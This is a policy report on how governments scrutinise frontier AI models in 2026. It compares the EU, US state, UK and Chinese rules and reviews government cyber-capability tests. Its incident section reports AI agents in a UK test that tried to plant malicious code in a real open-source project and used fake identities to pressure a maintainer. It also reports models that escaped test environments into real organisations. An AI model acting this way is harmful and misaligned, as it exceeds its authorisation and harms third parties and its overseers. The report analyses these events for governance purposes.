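They did remove the Commission's power to approve the code of practice through a legal act. Such an act could have given the code general validity across the EU, which might have put more pressure on companies like Meta that had not signed.

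The same amendments also strengthened the AI Office, which now has sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. For these systems, the office can inspect a company's European premises, copy its records and seal its offices during an inspection. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. These powers enforce the rules on products, not the separate duties for models, and the EU has just postponed many of the product rules.

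The Trump administration has criticised the EU's digital rules in general, and Stan mentions a threat of tariffs. This could make the Commission hesitate to recall an American model, even if its legal case is strong. Nearly all the models with systemic risk that European companies most want are American, so a recall would also hurt those companies.

### California's S.B. 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed S.B. 53 on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. The details here come from the enacted text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

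The law covers anyone who trains a frontier model, which it defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

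By the day a new model launches, the company must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It can black out trade secrets and security details. About every three months, it also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally.

Large developers must comply with whatever framework they publish, but the state does not judge whether it is good enough. The requirement gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. OpenAI slowed development of Astra in August because its Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards. If that is also its framework under S.B. 53, ignoring it would have been illegal in California. The company could have rewritten the framework instead, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

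The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than half an hour, so the embarrassment of a public lawsuit would probably deter it more than the fine.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone could die or suffer serious injury. The definition is narrow. The theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if someone is hurt or killed, or if the harm reaches the catastrophic scale. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under S.B. 53 to report the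 Hugging Face break-in, one of the most serious incidents of the year.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage such incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These rules don't cover an engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job, though California's general whistleblower law may still help.

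Outsiders will struggle to tell how well these rules work. California's public records law does not apply to incident reports. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish summaries of the reports without naming companies.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to S.B. 53. Like S.B. 53, it uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

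New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. But CSIS points out that the act has no whistleblower protection. An employee in New York who learns that a company is hiding an incident will have to rely on other laws.

Both states started with tougher proposals. California's earlier S.B. 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York omit this requirement, according to CSIS. California also dropped a requirement for independent audits from S.B. 53 and raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to satisfy opponents, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 53*. New York dropped mandatory outside evaluation too, but Illinois's S.B. 315, which CSIS described in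 mid-2026 as recently approved, requires it.

### How far the three laws reach

| | EU AI Act | S.B. 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours |
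| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | No |
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Of the five degrees of scrutiny, the two state laws impose only disclosure. They require a company to assess its own risks, but no official has to examine the model. The AI Act also requires disclosure, and it lets the Commission test a model, limit it or have it withdrawn when the Commission sees a reason. The Act does not require approval before release, which is what American commentators meant by licensing.

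These duties can still slow a launch a little, because a developer has to finish its assessments and paperwork first. Most leading developers were already doing much of this work, and CSIS concludes that the modest laws that passed mirror existing industry practice, while stricter proposals failed. The main effect of these laws may be to stop a company from quietly abandoning its safety work when a competitor gets ahead.

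### The federal effort to override state law

The Trump administration has opposed even this light form of regulation when states impose it. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended directing federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state laws interfered with the commission's work. According to CSIS, the executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones.

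An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law. Congress had already dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, and Illinois acted after it, so the threat did not stop states from legislating. It may have made them more cautious about what they passed.

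Preemption by Congress would be a bigger threat. Under its own terms, S.B. 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the White House asked Congress for a preemptive law in March 2026. Whether developers then faced less scrutiny would depend on what Congress put in place of the state rules. S.B. 53 already provides that California can let developers follow an equally strict federal rule on reporting incidents instead of the state's own.

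The administration's position is strange, because it fought state laws requiring companies to publish safety plans and six months later ordered a company to cut off every foreign user of two models. Officials could reply that national security is a federal matter and that fifty sets of state rules would be a burden. That is a fair argument about who should regulate, but it does not make the federal approach any less burdensome.

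Statutes are strong evidence that some scrutiny will last. Biden's reporting duty ended on the next president's first day. The EU kept its duties on frontier models even when it rewrote its rules to reduce burdens. S.B. 53 stays in force until California changes it, a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. A developer that sells in all three places can plan on publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents for years.

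Statutes are much weaker evidence that governments are holding models back. The Commission has had a clear power to recall models since August, but its only known actions against frontier developers have been to ask questions and issue a warning. In June, the US government took two models off the market in an evening, on a much less certain legal basis. The Commission's response to OpenAI and Anthropic will be the first real indication of whether it is willing to use its stronger powers.

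## Britain, China and agreements between governments

Britain has a well-established government body for testing frontier models, but no law requires developers to submit their models. China requires companies to get official acceptance before they offer a chatbot to the public, though the assessment is mostly about what the chatbot may say. Many other countries learned from the June directive that Washington could cut off their access to American models.

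### Testing by agreement in Britain

Rishi Sunak's government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. Its researchers measure models' dangerous skills, such as hacking, and try to get around developers' safeguards. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on research into more than 30 frontier systems, as Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh note in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

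The institute depends on developers' consent and has no power to delay a release. A company can refuse to hand over a model, restrict what the testers see, or provide the model too late for the results to affect the launch.

A voluntary arrangement also lets a company influence what the public learns. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) published a transcript of a parliamentary hearing on 30 November. At the hearing, Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He did not name the evaluator. The same thing could happen to any tester that needs a company's permission.

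Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. It has not yet introduced a bill. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for one in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee wanted a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and for the organisations that use their systems, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

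The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, so its bill would cover far more than frontier models. But its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also discusses pre-market testing by regulators in a chapter on problems with existing protections.

The government replied on 20 November and stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Those regulators can act when an employer or a bank uses AI unlawfully, but none is responsible for deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release.

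### The proposed Manchester Compact

Ten days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees. He read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute stressed its uncertainty but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also said that companies were already using AI to build their next models.

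Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", based on four principles:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in;
- developers disclose the risks they know about and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes, and developers keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

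The third principle could change developers' work the most. Burnham told the committee that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", where they could follow a model through training instead of seeing it shortly before launch. He did not say whether a company could refuse to let them in.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, after the group's meeting in Miami. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before that meeting, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), and Britain hopes for agreement at a summit in November 2027. That is a long time in an industry where OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in a little over four months. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit.

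When asked about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, and the government has set no timetable for a bill. There is a reasonable case for this order, because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, and a company facing unusual British rules might launch later in Britain. The case against it is that the G20 works by consensus, so if Britain waits for the G20, either the American or Chinese government can delay British law by withholding agreement. Even a G20 declaration would not normally bind anyone.

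American agreement looked unlikely in September. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" at the United Nations, hours after President Trump told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". By late November Trump was talking about guardrails, and Burnham borrowed the word when he presented his principles.

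Some governments wanted to go further than Britain. Finland and Norway launched an initiative for international control of AI that same week in September, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. The Finnish-led declaration called for mandatory pre-release measures and human control. Britain had not signed it by 22 September, according to *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026). The British government therefore had not endorsed making developers use its unusually good testers, though staying out may help it mediate between Washington and everyone else.

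Britain's latest budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, though the Prime Minister's Office did not say how much would go to testing. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Business Quarter notes that ministers could add further requirements through the bill, but Burnham accepted that the bill does not fully deal with AI. British officials therefore have more money and political attention than a year ago, but they still lack power over the release of a model.

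### Filing and security assessment in China

Chinese regulators already decide whether the public may use a new AI service. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most general-purpose chatbots. The company normally cannot launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing, so the requirement works much like a licence.

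The company first carries out a security assessment and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with details of its training data and its test questions. Officials there review the application and try out the model, and then the national office makes the final decision. It had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

A technical standard from February 2024 shows what the assessment examines. It lists 31 kinds of risk, ranging from content that undermines state power to discrimination, breaches of privacy and stolen trade secrets. The company must meet several numerical targets:

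- Of at least 1,000 sampled test questions, the model must answer 90% or more acceptably.
- It must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer.

The last target stops a company from passing with a model that avoids every mention of politics. If officials ask the model 300 legitimate questions about Chinese history and government, it can decline no more than 15.

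Under the same standard, companies should pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make malware and biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these. A model could meet the standard without anyone measuring the kind of hacking skills that alarmed American officials in Mythos. Also, only companies that offer a service to the public in China have to file. A company that only uses a model internally does not, and one that only posts weights for download probably does not either.

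China added to these rules in 2026 with measures on human-like chatbots in April and a policy document on AI agents in May, according to Qiao and colleagues. Both are about how people use AI, and there is no public sign that the Chinese government has held back an advanced model because of what it can do. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and planned to release its weights publicly within two weeks.

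That openness may not last. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that China could restrict later models, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Beijing could do this through its catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with permission. In 2020 it expanded the catalogue to cover recommendation algorithms like TikTok's, which gave it a say over any sale of the app.

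### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported at the time. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. What they agreed there depends on who is describing it:

- Trump said that both sides thought some "joint guardrails" necessary, but gave no details.
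- China's official account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".
- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that this appeared in no written statement released after the talks.

The most specific of these promises is therefore the least well documented. Bessent's version would affect how armed forces use AI, but it is one official's recollection, and China could deny it without contradicting anything it has published. China's published wording allows very different readings, because a person who approves an AI system's every action has control of it, but so, arguably, does a person who can switch it off but never looks at it.

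In an earlier statement that was narrower and firmer, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its written summary of their meeting. The talks on AI that American and Chinese officials held in Geneva in May 2024 are a less encouraging precedent for the new dialogue, because they ended without a joint statement.

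None of the 2026 commitments would delay a model's release. The incident channel could still lead to more scrutiny, because officials can only warn another government about incidents they know of. American officials would therefore have a new reason to ask developers for prompt reports, which no federal law specific to AI now requires.

Other international agreements have mostly created forums for discussion. In 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the United Nations held its first global dialogue on governing AI. A network of national testing bodies has gone further by running joint tests. Qiao and colleagues describe these efforts but mention no international body with the power to inspect a model or stop its release.

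### A comparison of 24 countries

Qiao and colleagues also tried to measure how well prepared governments are. They examined 24 countries, of which 13 are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income and three are poorer. The group includes the United States, China, Britain, France, Germany, India and Brazil. For each country, they looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a law requires companies to report AI incidents. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and rated each country on every indicator, using tiers from S (the best) down to D.

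A country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets. Two of the indicators are closest to the question of who controls a release:

| Tier | Testing | Control of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| S | Published results of attacks on particular models, published tests of whole systems or agents, and arrangements for assessment before release | Approval or filing rules, required safeguards, published access controls, a way to suspend or withdraw a system, and an actual restriction since 2024 |
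| A | Both kinds of published results; or system tests, assessment before release and official guidance | A way to withdraw a system and an actual restriction, plus either approval rules, or required safeguards and published pre-release tests |
| B | Published results of attacks; or assessment before release, plus system tests or guidance | Approval rules or required safeguards, plus published access controls, published pre-release tests or an actual restriction |
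| C | Assessment before release, system tests or guidance | Approval rules, required safeguards, published access controls or a way to withdraw a system |
| D | None of the above | None of the conditions for C |

The researchers treat S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". Fewer than 40% of the countries (nine at most) reached that level for testing, and about a fifth (roughly five) reached it for control of deployment, one of the weakest results in the study. About two-thirds reached it for setting and updating technical standards. Governments have found it much easier to write standards than to acquire the staff and powers to examine a model or stop its release.

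The scores are a poor guide to how much restriction developers face. A government that forced a model off the market, as the Commerce Department did in June, would get only a D for that action alone, because the lower tiers reward standing rules. The United States presumably scores better than that because its companies publish safety documents and the study includes state laws. Decisions by privacy regulators also count, so Italy's January 2025 order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which was about personal data, would help Italy's score for controlling deployment. The indicator also treats "approval, licensing or filing" as equivalent, so China's checks on political content could earn the same credit as a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

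Secret scrutiny is hard to score from public documents. The researchers used news reports to find leads but based their judgments on primary sources, and the White House has not published its testing framework. They acknowledge that an arrangement may exist even if they found no evidence of it. They could also overrate a country that publishes an impressive procedure its officials seldom use, which they try to limit by asking for records of enforcement on some points.

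The project belongs to the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Most of the writing group came from Chinese institutions, though one of its three leaders works at the University of Cambridge. The report does not rank countries, which leaves less room for national bias. Its larger limitation here is that it is the first in a planned annual series. It describes the situation on 31 August 2026 and cannot show whether scrutiny is growing until the researchers repeat it.

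### Countries that depend on American models

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Before June, governments elsewhere could treat their dependence on foreign AI as an ordinary risk of buying from foreign suppliers. Then customers in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning, and no contract could help them because Anthropic was obeying a legal order. The French president said publicly that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight.

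Washington's choice of early users adds to this uncertainty. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an Indian policy newsletter piece, argues that the aim of American oversight has changed from protecting the public from AI to using AI to strengthen the country. If so, foreign customers have little reason to expect US officials to consider their interests.

Woodward and Rogoyski think few countries can solve the problem by building their own frontier models. A single training run for a large frontier model will probably cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and the cost keeps rising. They recommend a mixture of cheaper measures instead.

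One option is to negotiate with Washington for access, much as governments negotiate over energy supplies. They could ask for published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Washington may want major concessions in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for a close partnership on AI. American promises of access may also be unreliable. Despite decades of alliance with the United States, European countries built their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because Washington could deny them GPS in a crisis.

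Hosting models locally gives a government more control. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that computers for sensitive public services would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. But the government would still need chips, which are mostly American designs, and a model to run on them. American companies rarely share the weights of their best models. Isambard-AI, Britain's leading public AI supercomputer, also draws only about 5 megawatts of power, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

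Open-weight models fill part of the gap, since no foreign official can switch off a copy that a country already holds. They have become much better, though a joint British and American test in July found Kimi K3 still well behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. They also need a lot of hardware, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. Anyone can remove their safeguards, and China might stop releasing new models. Washington was reported in July to be considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Such limits could leave both an ally's main supply and its backup subject to American decisions. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store their own copies of the weights rather than rely on a website or cloud service.

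Small countries can also pool their money. The EU hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including four or five centres with about 100,000 chips each. SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000. The European centres will still use imported chips and pay roughly twice the American price for electricity. Shared ownership is also difficult because the partners would have to decide who gets priority if they all lose access to American models on the same day.

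Woodward and Rogoyski answer the objection that June was an aberration by arguing that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. That is plausible, but Washington is not known to have cut off a model in this way again. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the danger to national security is still mostly in the future, because attackers usually get in through unpatched software and weak passwords. They think a country with little money would gain more security today by fixing those problems than by training a model.

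Dependence also makes it harder for these governments to scrutinise developers, because a ministry that fears losing a model has a reason to go easy on its supplier. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives foreign governments some leverage and the companies a reason to cooperate. That leverage did not stop Washington from acting in June.

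## Capability tests, security incidents and the capacity to judge them

The best reason to expect more scrutiny is that AI models keep getting better at hacking, the skill that first alarmed American officials. Government tests provide strong evidence of this improvement. It is much less clear that officials respond by restricting models, or that they have the staff and the tests to judge what developers show them.

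### What government testers have found

In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described how AI models had improved at attacking a realistic simulation of a company's network. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, over eighteen months the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model completed the attack. The models struggled with reverse engineering and with managing several processes at once, and defenders could have spotted their activity fairly easily.

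Part of this was out of date within weeks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and UK AISI tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute also set it shorter puzzles, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025.

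Anthropic made a bigger claim, that the model had by itself found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Woodward and Rogoyski note that this kind of capability reportedly triggered the June directive. They also suspect that some of the industry's warnings about its own products are a form of marketing, and this claim came from the company selling the model. Still, later events fit Anthropic's claim fairly well. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports a speech in which the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that by November the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

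OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well as Claude Mythos in tests of hacking skill. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI sees this skill as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, developers can't easily make a model better at programming without also making it better at hacking, and officials who worry about hacking have a reason to examine almost every new flagship model.

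In July UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each known flaw into a working attack and earns credit for every stage it reaches. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The last and most serious stage lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never reached it, while the best closed models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

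Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, where it completed one attempt in ten:

| Model | Weights | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Open | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Open | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models tested by July | Closed | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

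The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the versions available to customers would have helped an attacker less. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack. The network also had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

Both Astra models beat Zero Energy, UK AISI's newest range, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. The range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start, that the institute had again disabled the model's safeguards, and that no security team was watching.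 UK AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the results can't show whether Anthropic or Google is level with OpenAI.

UK AISI also estimates how quickly these skills are growing. It measures how long a task, timed by how long a human expert would need, a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the figure was doubling every eight months, or slightly less than threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The exact rate is uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. The direction is not in serious doubt, since METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found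 a similar pace for software work in general.

### Whether officials respond to capability

In 2026, the models with the greatest measured skill did not face the tightest limits. GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview in British tests and was already publicly available in June, when the Commerce Department drove Fable, a weakened relative of Mythos, off the market. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber skill "High", one level below "Critical", but officials kept it in a limited preview for 13 days. The far more capable GPT-6.2 Astra reached subscribers on its first day.

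Officials may have been reacting out of surprise. Mythos was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and it arrived when Washington had no procedure for such a model. By November, officials had seen several strong models launch without an obvious disaster. They may also have cared more about safeguards than raw skill, as OpenAI's improvements between June and September would suggest. Under either explanation, more capable models would lead to more testing but not necessarily to more delays.

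Governments can also respond by telling others to improve their defences. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now. Britain has no power to hold back a model, so advice was the obvious course. The US government had already shown that it could hold one back, but it is not known to have acted on the results.

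Real attacks might move officials more than simulated ones. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, and that the agent had done an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Evidence of a wider increase came on 24 November, when the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

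The rise in AI-driven attacks is worrying, but it is weak support for restricting frontier models. The NCSC said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new ability. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency blamed much of the rise on hacking software combined with cheap open models or with model access sold by illegal resellers. A pre-release review in Washington would have done little to prevent most of these attacks.

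### The accidents of summer 2026

The best-known AI security incidents of 2026 were accidents during tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's got into three other organisations. Meta then disclosed in early August that its AI had also hacked another company. According to Martin, Google's models reached real systems during security evaluations that summer as well.

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished its testing framework within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. The Hugging Face break-in can't be why the framework exists, because the president had already ordered the framework on 2 June, with a deadline of 1 August, but it may have influenced the details. The accidents are more likely to have influenced the commitment six companies signed at the end of September, because that dealt with internal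 controls.

The connection is clearest in Europe, where the Commission's requests for information covered, among other things, whether test environments could contain the models. The Commission's new powers began in August, so it would probably have sent some requests even without the accidents, but its questions about containment are hard to explain without the accidents. No government is known to have acted specifically in response to Meta's disclosure.

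In late July, during a routine cyber test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the agents ran on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, disabled some safeguards and not told them explicitly what they must not do online. AISI stopped the tests and published an account, *Incident Report*, in August.

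The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests for roughly two months. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, with help from the NCSC. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it was able to resume most of the work by 1 October. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra during the pause, and it is unclear whether the pause reduced what British testers could do with the model before launch.

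Woodward and Rogoyski object to the claim that models in such accidents had "gone rogue". They argue that OpenAI's models followed instructions to find complicated paths through a computer system, and that people had failed to enforce any boundaries. They see the accidents mainly as failures of containment. They also complain that policymakers concentrate on the terms of models' public release, although such terms would not have prevented OpenAI's accident.

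A government could follow the June order's procedure perfectly and still learn nothing about how securely a laboratory tests its models, which is a serious gap in release review. Under the order, a developer offers a model to officials shortly before giving it to trusted partners, by which time the developer's own staff may have been testing and using it for months. Reviews could even add to the danger, because testers switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability, and government demands for more evidence would mean more of these tests. In October two senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, urged federal agencies to test more rigorously for models that escape their test environments, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). That would help officials learn which models are likely to escape, but not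 whether a company's test environments are secure.

### Whether governments can judge what they ask to see

CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year to do the work the AI Action Plan assigns it, Axios reported in July. That estimate depends on how one reads the plan's long list of jobs for CAISI. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute also told Axios that the government had failed to recruit and keep technical experts, and that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go to work for it.

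Governments need money for testing mostly to pay specialists who can build a convincing network, notice when a result looks wrong and keep an agent from reaching the real internet. These specialists can earn far more at the companies they would be examining. The computing is cheap by comparison. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so CAISI's present budget would pay for more than 170,000 attempts.

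CAISI has done useful work on a small budget. With UK AISI, it published results for Kimi K3 a week after the model's launch and four days before the planned release of the weights. The two institutes had to be selective in their testing because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber skill on ExploitBench alone. The speed was still impressive, and it suggests that two governments can share scarce testers.

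Money also can't fully stop tests from becoming too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of UK AISI's longest short-format tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Once models score close to 100%, a test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Judging by the headline of Kovacs's *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026), Zero Energy may already have this problem. An agency testing models that double their reach every few months has to keep designing new tests at about the same speed.

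The result also depends on how long the tester lets the model work and which version is tested. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money might get further. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the range six times in ten, up from three, and also completed a second range that the earlier version had failed. Officials who approve a model in March may therefore be wrong about the version customers are using by May, even if it has the same name.

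Other dangers are getting attention more slowly. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, unveiled a test of 600 unpublished chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. It was the first test from a partnership that the company and CAISI announced in February 2025. (The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) About 30 frontier models answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best answered 67% correctly. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised it as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISSI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had announced a separate platform for grading models on data they have not seen before (Kelley,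 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

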